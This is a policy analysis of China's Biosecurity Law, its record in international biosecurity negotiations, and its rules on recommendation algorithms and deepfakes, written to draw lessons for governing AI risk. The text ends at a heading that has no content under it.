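The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) puts biosecurity under the "central leading body for national security", which is the National Security Commission, a Party organ that Xi chairs. Below it, a National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism brings together the military and the ministries for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs. The mechanism has an office and an expert committee, and every province must set up an equivalent. China has no comparable statutory body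 for AI.

The Biosecurity Law assigns duties for responding to an outbreak. A doctor who finds a cluster of unexplained illness must report it promptly, and Article 29 forbids anyone to hide the report, delay it or obstruct the person making it. Disease control agencies analyse the data and forecast the spread, while governments at county level and above issue warnings. In a major outbreak, the law requires the national health, agriculture and forestry departments to meet immediately and send their conclusions to the National Security Commission and the State Council. The coordination mechanism then organises an investigation into the source.

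The law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only an organisation legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and it must obtain approval or file a record first. It must also assess the risks and prepare plans for controlling them and for responding to emergencies. Private individuals may not buy the equipment and biological agents on the government's control lists.

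The National People's Congress kept the system of graded pathogen laboratories that began in 2004 and wrote it into law. A high-level laboratory needs approval from provincial or national authorities before it experiments with a highly dangerous microbe, and must report on the work afterwards. Experiments with any microbe that China has eradicated or never had also need approval. If a microbe leaks or someone steals it, the laboratory must follow its emergency plan and notify the authorities.

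### Accidents and secrets

Besides guarding against accidents, the law declares Chinese sovereignty over the country's human genetic resources, the samples and data that the 2019 State Council regulation already covered. Foreign organisations may not collect or store the samples in China. A Chinese institution needs a permit to send samples abroad. To share the data with a foreign organisation, it must notify the government and submit a copy.

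The penalties suggest which breaches worried legislators most. The table gives the main ones as the National People's Congress passed them.

| Breach | Penalty for the organisation | Penalty for those responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenting on a highly dangerous pathogen without approval, or in a laboratory of too low a level | Order to stop and destroy or surrender the microbes; a warning | Dismissal, if disease spreads or other serious harm follows |
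| Ignoring the safety rules for biotechnology research | A warning and a possible fine of 20,000–200,000 yuan | None specified |
| Concealing or delaying a report of an outbreak | A warning | Disciplinary action; possible loss of licence |
| Collecting Chinese genetic resources, or using them in international research, without approval | 500,000–5 million yuan, or 5–10 times the illegal gains | A five-year ban, in serious cases |
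| Collecting or exporting them as a foreign organisation | 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times the illegal gains | None specified |
| Doing research that the state prohibits | 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times the illegal gains | 100,000–200,000 yuan and a ban of ten years to life |

An unapproved experiment on a deadly virus therefore brings a warning if nothing escapes, while unapproved research with a foreign partner on Chinese DNA brings a fine of at least half a million yuan. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Criminal Law also punishes people who endanger public health. But a penalty that depends on serious harm does little to discourage a laboratory from taking risks that will probably turn out fine. Legislators did create a severe penalty for scientists, shown in the last row of the table, and officials later reused it almost unchanged in Order 818 on medical research.

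Some provisions serve both safety and security. Checking who enters a high-level laboratory keeps out untrained staff as well as thieves and spies. Other provisions favour secrecy over safety. Article 86 applies the state secrets rules to biosecurity information that officials classify, and Article 87 lets the Central Military Commission write its own biosecurity rules for the armed forces.

AFP's *China beefs up laws to handle epidemics, protect whistleblowers* (2020) reported that the Biosecurity Law gives everyone a right to report acts that endanger biosecurity. However, these reports go to the authorities, and only government departments may release major biosecurity information to the public. Anyone who spreads "false biosecurity information" can face a police penalty, so a doctor who warns the public before officials have confirmed an outbreak still takes a risk.

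### Putting the law into practice

The Standing Committee amended the law on 26 April 2024, after a government reorganisation moved oversight of human genetic resources from the science ministry to the National Health Commission. Wu's *Navigating China's Evolving Approach to Human Genetic Resources* describes the transfer as an attempt to simplify regulation and encourage biotech innovation. Caixin Global's *China to finalize looser controls on human genetic material this year* (2024) reported that the commission planned to further revise the detailed rules, possibly loosening limits on the use of genetic material.

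China has already narrowed its controls on human genetic resources. Song, Liu and Meng (2025), in *Statistic tells*, counted 6,900 permits for work with these resources in 2022, 5,382 in 2023 and 2,214 in 2024. They attribute the drop mainly to rules issued in 2023, which removed clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data from the system and merged some overlapping permits. International projects made up 85 per cent of the permits in 2024, and American companies were still prominent among the foreign partners. The government seems to have kept control over what matters to it and dropped paperwork that was slowing drug development.

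The same study found no administrative penalties in this field from 2021 to 2024, although the science ministry had issued eight in the previous six years under weaker rules. Better compliance could explain this, since applicants may now withdraw a faulty permit voluntarily and avoid punishment. The courts did hear two criminal cases. One defendant had organised the collection of pregnant women's blood and sent it to Hong Kong to find out the baby's sex. The other had forged the seals of a hospital and an ethics committee to get a permit.

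Evidence on laboratory safety is harder to find. In December 2020, after the legislature had passed the law but before it took effect, 15 employees of a company in Chongqing tested positive for *Brucella*. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine*, traced the infections to a live vaccine. The Lanzhou leak had been public for a year by then, so at least one company doing similar work had apparently not learned from it.

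A 2026 report from the Asia Centre for Health Security, written by a fellow based in China, gives a mostly favourable account of the law. It credits the law with bringing scattered rules together and describes large investments in disease surveillance and high-level laboratories. It also finds that ministries' responsibilities overlap, that the new laboratories need stable funding for maintenance and regular staff training, and that science is moving faster than oversight of research that could help someone make a weapon. The report calls these natural areas for refinement. It states that it does not evaluate political decisions, so it does not address whether a local official would now pass on bad news.

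One gap is in the graded system itself. In March 2019, the science ministry published a draft regulation on the safety of biotechnology research that set out duties for each class of risk, according to CSIS's *China Adopts Biotechnology Regulation, Amid Authoritarianism Concerns*. Asia CHS counts this regulation among the instruments that support the law, but the text it cites is still the 2019 draft. Meanwhile, in April 2025, lawmakers revised China's law on infectious diseases. The new version, published by the National People's Congress (2025), has a chapter on monitoring, reporting and early warning.

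### The case that China is prone to an AI disaster

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, made the best-known pessimistic argument from this history. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), claims that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China". They have in mind accidents such as an AI system that helps create a new pathogen or a cyberattack that spreads out of control.

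Their argument has four premises.

1. Chinese society tolerates technological risk. In a 2022 Ipsos survey nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.
2. Censorship prevents learning. When the state hides accidents or the number of dead, the public cannot demand reform and officials have less reason to undertake it. The essay calls this "disaster amnesia".
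3. China is trying to overtake a leader. Challengers accept more risk than incumbents, and earlier Chinese campaigns to catch up ended badly, above all the Great Leap Forward, in which about 30 million people starved.
4. Officials make crises worse. They protect their careers by suppressing bad news, so a problem grows until nobody can hide it.

The last premise has the most evidence. Officials covered up the spread of HIV through blood sales in the 1990s, when at least a million people became infected. They also covered up the arrival of SARS in 2002. China then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up.

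COVID-19 tested those systems. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat that patients had an illness resembling SARS. Police summoned him and made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements, and the city announced that it had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. On 11 January a team under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. On 20 January the government acknowledged that the virus was spreading between people. Drexel and Kelley write that seven million people had left Wuhan by then, and that China misled the World Health Organization, which then gave other countries bad advice.

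The government partly corrected itself. It locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and after Li died of the disease, central investigators found that the police had acted improperly. Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand and apologised. But the early weeks mattered most, and the failure happened despite a system designed for exactly this situation. Article 29 of the Biosecurity Law is a second attempt to solve the same problem, and it has not yet been tested in a comparable outbreak.

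The argument's other premises are weaker. General optimism about AI is weak evidence of how engineers or regulators treat a dangerous model. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe Webster asked whether anyone in China was warning about the technology, and Kelley answered that relatively few people were and that their influence was unclear. That was fair in 2023 but soon became dated. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift in how people in China's AI sector discussed safety. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. It also found that China was relying more heavily on AI for economic growth, which fits the third premise.

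Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that China regulates AI, but argue that much of its legislation serves only to keep companies obedient and competitive. They also argue that China could build dangerous AI even if it is far behind, because developers can copy or steal a foreign model and remove its safeguards. They concede that the United States faces a high risk of its own.

The essay's main weakness is its choice of cases. It covers what Chinese disasters have in common but leaves out Chinese industries that became safer after an accident. It cites the 2011 train crash near Wenzhou as proof that reform after a scandal has "limited impacts on public safety", but that claim is hard to defend given the record since then.

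### Four industries that changed course

On 23 July 2011 lightning disabled signalling equipment on a high-speed line near Wenzhou, and one train ran into the back of another, killing forty people. Workers buried part of the wreckage within a day, then dug it up after a furious reaction online. The State Council froze approvals for new railways, ordered inspections and made trains run more slowly. In a report that December, its investigators blamed badly designed equipment and poor management, and named 54 officials for punishment. In 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the trains. Trains returned to 350 kilometres an hour only in 2017. The high-speed network has since become by far the largest in the world, and no later crash on it has killed nearly as many people.

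Five days after the tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, China's State Council responded by suspending approvals for new reactors and ordering safety checks on existing ones. When the suspension ended in October 2012, the government required more advanced designs and kept new plants on the coast. It still has not allowed the inland plants that several provinces wanted. China lost years of construction in an industry it badly wanted to expand, but it now approves about ten reactors a year.

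Airline safety improved over a longer period. After a series of fatal crashes in the 1990s and early 2000s, China's regulator tightened its supervision of airlines and worked closely with American officials and Boeing. A crash in 2010 killed 44 people, but Chinese airlines then flew for more than eleven years without another fatal passenger accident. In March 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, a day after the model's second crash. China's record on openness is worse. In March 2022 a China Eastern flight crashed, killing all 132 people on board, and three years later the authorities had still not published a final report.

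The most recent case involves AI directly. On 29 March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, seconds after its driver-assistance system warned the driver to take over. News of the crash spread widely online, and Xiaomi published a log of the car's last moments. Within three weeks, the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating their systems' abilities in advertisements and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. In September it published a draft compulsory safety standard. The ministry restrained the electric car industry even though it is one of the industries China is proudest of. It still let the technology advance, and that December it approved the first cars that may drive themselves under limited conditions.

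These cases contradict the claim that China cannot learn from disasters. In three of the four industries, the authorities also accepted a real economic cost, which the ban on heritable gene editing did not require.

They share some features that an AI accident might lack. A train crash is impossible to deny for long, its cause is usually a faulty part or procedure, and one regulator can order every operator to change. Passengers and foreign customers also notice whether the operators have complied. The Lanzhou leak was different because the bacteria were invisible and most of the people they infected did not know it. COVID-19 was also different because the first evidence was ambiguous and held by local officials who stood to lose by reporting it.

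The comparison therefore supports Drexel and Kelley's view of early warning but counts against their view of what happens after a disaster. The record suggests that if an AI system visibly killed people, in China or abroad, Beijing would slow the industry down and might well make it safer. It gives much less reason to expect that an engineer who saw a model behave dangerously in a test would get the news to Beijing in time, especially if local leaders were proud of the company that owned the model. China's confidential system for airline staff to report mistakes offers a partial remedy. The Biosecurity Law lacks such protection. It requires people to report and penalises those who do not, roughly as Chinese law already did before December 2019.

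## How has China behaved in international rule-making on risky biology?

The Biosecurity Law sets out the duties of Chinese laboratories and officials to the central government. Chinese diplomats have been negotiating the country's obligations to other countries since the 1990s, mostly in Geneva, where the World Health Organization (WHO) has its headquarters and governments discuss biological weapons. No other field offers a closer precedent for cooperation on AI hazards, because in both biology and AI, useful research can cause harm across borders and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is keeping its word.

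Much of China's record fits a common description: it readily backs voluntary codes and UN bodies but refuses to let foreigners examine specific Chinese failures. Its long campaign for bioweapons inspections is at least a partial exception.

### Foreign criticism and the genome editing summits

In 2003 criticism from scientists abroad quickly led the Chinese authorities to ban research on human-rabbit embryos, which Hui Zhen Sheng, a scientist in Shanghai, had created with official approval. Joy Zhang, a British academic, and two co-authors describe the consequences in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Britain later endorsed similar research after a parliamentary consultation that featured Sheng's views, but by then China had lost its lead because of the ban.

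China responded differently to a dispute in 2015. Huang Junjiu of Sun Yat-sen University had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies, which again caused an outcry abroad. The science and health ministries asked the bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei to draft a response. Some people urged China to denounce Huang, but Zhai pointed out that he had broken no Chinese or international rule, and the ministries took her advice. That December, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and American and British academies convened the first international summit on human genome editing, in Washington.

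The summit's organisers called heritable editing in patients irresponsible until researchers resolved the safety problems and society reached a broad consensus. China's 2024 guidelines follow that wording closely, so their drafters probably borrowed it. If so, China adopted the international standard, but only after a scandal and nearly nine years after the summit.

Zhai also sat on the expert committee that WHO set up after He Jiankui's announcement. The committee's 2021 recommendations, which are not binding, included a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research. Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, favour governing heritable editing through both the WHO framework and the Biological Weapons Convention. Xue works at Tianjin University, which has been central to China's diplomacy on biosecurity.

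Foreign condemnation added to the pressure on Beijing after 2018, but Chinese scholars seem to have had more influence on the details of the rules. When the government published a 32-page draft on regulating genetic research, academics from 16 institutions replied with 40 pages of revisions. They called the science ministry's approach nationalist and punitive, and some of their changes made it into the final text.

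Foreign attention could also make Chinese scholars' position harder. In February 2023 Zhang and the bioethicist Lei Ruipeng held an online meeting where about 110 people, most of them Chinese academics, could question He Jiankui. A *Nature* headline presented the meeting as a publicity stunt by He, and according to Zhang and her co-authors, the Chinese authorities used the article to justify silencing people who had spoken. Three weeks later, Chinese scholars still issued a statement protesting the secrecy around He's sentencing, hours before the legislature's annual session opened. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences read it out at the third summit, in London.

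### Inspectors for the bioweapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provides for no inspectors. China joined in 1984. In the 1990s, member states began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and admit inspectors. China submitted papers such as *Declaration formats* (1998), on what governments should disclose about their biodefence programmes. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft outright. The Bush administration argued that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. The negotiations collapsed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China regretted this outcome.

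China has continued to call for a protocol. It told a working group on strengthening the treaty that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance. In November 2025, the government published a policy paper advocating "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism", quoted in CBW Events' report *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

American policy is less clear. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system for verifying the treaty. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 delegates broadly agreed that a new group should study verification, but the American delegation wanted it to focus on the two articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. In August the Americans questioned the phrase "legally-binding".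 CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia, not China, as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The Working Group's final session starts on 7 December 2026.

There are reasons to discount China's position. China risks little by asking for inspections as long as Washington is likely to block them. In a 2011 working paper, China agreed to improve the annual reports that members exchange only if the changes took account of each state's circumstances, and it wanted governments to settle questions about the reports bilaterally. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive weapons programme until at least the 1980s and never declared it, while China says that it has always complied with the treaty.

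China's conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that it is not simply bluffing. It was an original member in 1997 and has since admitted international inspectors hundreds of times, often to ordinary chemical plants, under rules that apply to all members. No one knows how China would respond to a sudden inspection of a suspicious site, because no government has yet used the treaty's procedure for demanding one. The United States has its own reservations about that procedure, and a 1998 American law allows the president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

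### The Tianjin Guidelines

China has had more success with a voluntary code. It proposed a code of conduct for scientists at the bioweapons treaty's 2016 review conference, and in 2018 it hosted a seminar in Tianjin on a draft. Tianjin University then worked on the final text with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, and Johns Hopkins University in the United States. They published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists in July 2021, when relations between China and the United States were poor.

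The ten principles include training, managing risks throughout a project and considering possible misuse before publishing results. WHO has since included the guidelines in its guidance on responsible research. The guidelines do not require laboratories to report accidents or accept inspections. In a joint working paper with Pakistan, China encouraged institutions to adopt them voluntarily and adapt them to their own situation.

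Even this mild text has caused friction. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence in the working group's draft report that mentions the guidelines. CBW Events reports that China had already given up the word "endorse" and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

### The search for the origins of COVID-19

In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the pandemic. Within months, China had put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, which it justified on trade grounds and did not fully lift until 2024. China was more accommodating towards WHO. In May 2020 it supported a World Health Assembly resolution calling for work to identify the source of the virus, and in July it agreed the terms of a joint mission with WHO.

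China admitted three WHO missions. The first spent two days in Wuhan in January 2020. A larger one in February studied China's response to the outbreak and had no mandate to look for its source. Only the third, in early 2021, investigated the origins. Chinese officials gave the team an analysis of 174 early cases, about a third of them linked to Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, along with official data on deaths and respiratory illness.

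The joint report of March 2021 called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" and listed frozen imports as a possible route for the virus into China. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not think the assessment "was extensive enough" and asked for fuller data in future, according to Fortune (2021). The United States, Japan, Britain and other countries criticised the findings in a joint statement.

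Cooperation broke down that summer. In July WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China's deputy health minister, Zeng Yixin, publicly rejected the plan. Chinese scientists did carry out one of the studies that the joint report had recommended, testing 43,850 stored samples from Wuhan blood donors. They reported no antibodies to the virus, which suggests that it was not spreading widely before December 2019. In early 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic sequences from the Huanan market on an international database, then withdrew them after foreign scientists had downloaded them. The *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, issued by an expert group advising WHO, called for all such data to be made public.

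That group's latest report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), concluded that most of the available evidence supports a natural origin, with the virus passing to people from bats or through another animal. The group could not establish when, where or how this happened. It also could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the health records of laboratory staff or documents on biosafety in Wuhan. The group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, 23 of the original 27 members restated the main conclusions.

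China also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences collected from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, according to WHO (2025). The animal data could strengthen the case for a natural origin, so protecting a laboratory cannot be the whole reason for the secrecy. A market origin would embarrass Beijing too, since China had promised after SARS to control the wildlife trade. In an April 2025 policy paper, the Chinese government maintained that it had shared its findings openly and that the search for the virus's origin should move to the United States.

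The group also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the virus's origins, and did not get everything it wanted. But the biggest gaps are in the information about Wuhan, which only China can provide.

### A pandemic agreement that nobody has signed

WHO negotiations on a pandemic treaty began soon after China refused the laboratory audits. Huang, Jiang and Kumah (2024), in *China and the WHO pandemic treaty*, transcribed what Chinese delegates said in the public sessions up to October 2023. The delegates insisted that WHO should investigate an outbreak only with the affected country's consent, and they opposed "invasive" ways of checking compliance. They also wanted countries to be able to opt out of particular provisions. One draft required states to ensure that activities under their control did not damage other countries. China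 proposed instead that states should "duly consider the interests" of those countries.

The paper presents these positions as typical of developing countries, and some are, such as China's request for technology transfer and financing for poorer members. But China, unlike most developing countries, had just turned down an investigation of its own laboratories, and a rule requiring consent would protect it if another were proposed.

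The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. China voted for it and pledged $500 million to WHO over five years. The agreement is legally binding on countries that join, but it gives WHO no power to dictate national policy or enter a country uninvited. The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, took no part in the final negotiations (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

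No country has signed the agreement yet, because it cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens. Many poorer countries will share samples and genetic data only if they receive some of the resulting vaccines and drugs. African governments want manufacturers to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it free.

China's written proposals for the annex start from states' sovereignty over their biological resources, the principle behind its own limits on exporting genetic data. Anyone could see basic data, but only vetted laboratories could see high-risk data. A manufacturer's participation would depend on whether its home country had joined the agreement. Health Policy Watch's *China Ties Manufacturers’ Access to Pathogen Information to Host Country’s Commitment* calls this condition a dig at the United States, whose companies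 would lose out.

China's proposed definition of a dangerous pathogen could matter more in an emergency. It would cover only pathogens that are highly transmissible and highly virulent, lack effective countermeasures, and show clear potential to spread between regions. A virus like the one that causes COVID-19 might not qualify until officials acknowledged that it was spreading between people, and by then the most useful time for sharing samples would have passed.

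WHO's members missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the PABS annex. Four months later, they were still discussing the definition and what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members now aim to finish by May 2027.

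### Routine checks and awkward questions

It is hard to call resistance to inspection a Chinese trait, because the United States ended the negotiations on a bioweapons protocol and has left WHO altogether. Other great powers have behaved worse than either country. In 1979, anthrax from a secret Soviet weapons plant killed about seventy people in Sverdlovsk, and the government hid the cause (Patrick and Barton 2024, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*).

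China and the United States differ more in how much their own institutions reveal. After anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI publicly blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Congress has since held hearings on American funding for coronavirus research in Wuhan and published officials' emails. China's legislature and press have done nothing comparable, so the world loses much more information when China turns foreign investigators away.

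The common description of China's conduct is therefore too broad. China will accept binding rules, and even inspectors, when inspections are routine and apply to every member. It resists inspections that would follow a suspected failure in China and produce findings other governments could use to blame it. The genome editing case provides little evidence about China's response to inspections, because foreign scientists asked for better rules and more openness but never for an inspection.

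An AI agreement could include both routine inspections and accident inquiries. Regular visits to declared data centres would resemble the inspections China already allows at its chemical plants. An international inquiry into an accident at a Chinese AI company would be much closer to the audits China rejected in 2021, and its record gives little reason to expect it would accept one.

The bioweapons protocol remains the hardest case to interpret, because the 2001 draft combined routine visits with investigations of suspected violations. China says it wants an effective verification mechanism, but it has not had to agree to the details of one since the United States left the negotiations. If the United States returned, China would have to say which of its laboratories foreign inspectors could enter and who could demand an inspection.

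## Why did China regulate recommendation algorithms, and what did the rules change?

In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Toutiao was a hugely popular news app owned by ByteDance, the company that also created TikTok, and a recommendation algorithm chose what each reader saw. Such algorithms record what a person opens and how long they stay, estimate how likely they are to open each new item, and put the most likely ones at the top. They update these estimates as the person reacts, so two people can open the same app and see different front pages.

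Since 1949, the Party had largely been able to choose the country's top stories. Commercial newspapers and websites had weakened that power, but, as Sheehan explains, officials could always find whoever chose a story and hold them responsible. Toutiao used an algorithm instead of a person to choose stories, and its feed followed readers' interests even when they differed from the Party's.

China's first binding rule devoted to recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, nearly four years after the download ban. The rule also included protections for shoppers and delivery riders, and it created an algorithm registry that the CAC later used for chatbots.

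### From scolding to rule-making

The trouble began in December 2016, when ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that its Toutiao app matched readers with what interested them, vulgar or not. He did not want to teach anyone values, and he saw no need for an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied that month, without naming the app, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and harming the people who create content.

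ByteDance tried to appease regulators. After the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, the company replaced the app's default feed within two days with a channel promoting the Party's message. In January 2018 it held a public event where an engineer explained how the algorithm worked. The authorities still imposed the download ban, and the broadcasting regulator permanently closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang Yiming apologised and promised to bring his algorithms into line with national values.

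Some of the complaints were fair. State television had accused Toutiao of showing readers dubious medical advertisements, two years after the death of Wei Zexi, a student who had found his cancer treatment through Baidu. An employee of a different news app told Sheehan that whenever its number of monthly users fell, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. But summoning a company or banning downloads of its app gave other companies little idea of what an acceptable algorithm would look like.

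In early 2019 the CAC therefore asked an industry alliance of companies, universities and government bodies to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The alliance's committee drafted a voluntary pledge and a set of technical requirements, and by 2020 companies could apply for a certificate based on them. In December 2019 the CAC issued a broad rule on online content, telling platforms to intervene by hand in lists of trending topics. The rule mentioned users' right to choose without explaining what that meant.

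The pandemic slowed this work until the Party called for rules on both technologies in its December 2020 outline. The CAC published its draft rules on algorithms in August 2021, during a wider government campaign against technology companies. The CAC has few technical specialists of its own, and Sheehan writes that officials may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation.

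### What the rules require

The final *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) set very different penalties for breaches of their main duties.

| Duty | What companies must do | Penalty set by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Register any algorithm that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, within ten working days of launch, and submit a self-assessment | Warning; 10,000–100,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is grave |
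| User choice | Let users switch off personalisation and delete the tags that describe them | Same |
| Addiction | Avoid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Same |
| "Positive energy" | Spread uplifting content and show mainstream values on front pages and trending lists | None; other laws apply |
| Security assessment | For services that can shape opinion, carry out the assessment that existing state rules prescribe | None; other laws apply |
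| Pricing | Avoid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits | None; other laws apply |
| Workers | Protect pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set orders, pay and hours | None; other laws apply |

The top fine of about $15,000 is trivial for a company like ByteDance. Regulators can also order a service to suspend updates, which would hurt much more.

The rules attach no fine to the Party's main concern, "positive energy". They refer that duty and the duty towards delivery riders to other laws, which served the Party far better than the riders. The CAC already had strong powers over online content and had shown in 2018 that it could keep an app out of app stores. Chinese labour law, however, mainly protects people in a formal employment relationship, which many riders lack.

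The rules on trending lists reflect the same priority. Companies may not manipulate the lists to influence public opinion, yet they must intervene in them to promote mainstream values. The drafters also removed the August draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". They added a clause against using algorithms to restrict competitors, probably at the request of the market regulator, which had joined as a signatory.

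### How delivery riders got into an internet rule

Alongside its rules on news feeds, the regulation has a clause on workers. The clause grew out of "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", an article published in September 2020 by *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publishing house. At the time, Meituan and Ele.me controlled 98 per cent of a food delivery market with about six million riders. Their software assigned orders, set delivery times and calculated pay, and competition between the two companies had pushed times and pay as low as they could go. The article described riders running red lights to meet their deadlines, and one who died when a bus hit him. It relied on years of research by Chinese sociologists, who had drawn on American studies of algorithms.

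The article caused an uproar. Ele.me let customers wait five more minutes and Meituan added eight minutes of flexibility, but many commentators complained that this just shifted the burden to customers. State media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" and adopt a "moderate" one, and the CAC included the worker clause in its draft the following month. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause. He adds that the CAC is especially sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors what people write online.

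The authorities did not welcome pressure from the riders themselves, and police often detained strike leaders. In January 2021 a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards police arrested a prominent labour organiser.

The delivery companies responded to the rules. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan states in a public filing that its software makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. However, Sheehan's only evidence about working conditions was anecdotal, and it suggested that delivery work was still gruelling and precarious.

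More recent reports describe improvements, though these took years. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that delivery apps in parts of Suzhou began extending riders' deadlines to cover time spent at red lights in late July 2026, almost six years after the *Renwu* article. Meituan and its two main rivals have promised to do the same in Beijing. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a rider in Tianjin describes getting about 50 minutes in heavy rain for orders that normally allow 30. Meituan has also held 11 rounds of disclosure to explain to riders how it assigns orders and sets pay. State media have a strong incentive to present such changes favourably, and neither report includes figures on accidents or earnings.

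In October 2026 the labour ministry proposed a rule that comes much closer to providing what riders lacked. Tang (2026), in *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers*, says it would cover millions of people who fall outside traditional employment law. Platforms would have to avoid targets that encourage excessive work, and a human would have to review any decision to suspend or ban a worker (Sixth Tone, *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules*, 2026). Platforms would also have to answer a worker's complaint about pay, hours or a ban within 48 hours.

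The draft would also require companies to explain their algorithms to workers. The 2022 rules already made companies publish the basic principles of their algorithms for users, but opaque algorithms have long been among workers' top concerns, according to a legal scholar quoted in Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*. The CAC's clause drew policy attention to riders and changed some software, but it did not give riders rights they could easily enforce. A different ministry is now trying to give them such rights.

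### Deepfakes become "deep synthesis"

China developed its deepfake rules alongside its algorithm rules. In February 2019 someone calling himself "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and he took it down within two days. By April legislators had added a ban on such forgeries to the draft Civil Code. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and in November the CAC and two other agencies required conspicuous labels on fake video and audio made with deep learning.

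The full regulation took longer. The CAC published a draft in January 2022, and the rules came into force on 10 January 2023. They require companies to do the following:

- put a digital watermark on everything their tools generate or edit, and a visible label on anything that could mislead the public;
- register users under their real names;
- check both what users ask for and what the software produces;
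- remind users to get consent before they alter someone's face or voice.

The rules bar anyone from removing the labels and require companies that supply the underlying technology to file with the registry too, according to the text published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. They also ban fake news and require content to follow "the correct political direction".

Much of the early Chinese thinking about deepfakes came from the United States. Almost every early article in Chinese state media cited American research, including a Pentagon project for detecting fake videos and an explainer from the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese readers also learned about a fake video of Barack Obama that the director Jordan Peele made with BuzzFeed. Foreign ideas seem to have mainly influenced how Chinese officials and experts understood the problem, since the political clauses closely resemble China's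 older rules on online content.

Industry influenced the rules' vocabulary. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, argued in a report that the term "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead and warned against hasty regulation. The CAC adopted both the term and the report's broad view of the field, so the rules cover AI-generated text and ordinary image editing as well as face swaps. Tencent may have ended up with milder rules that applied to far more of its business.

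### What companies tell the registry

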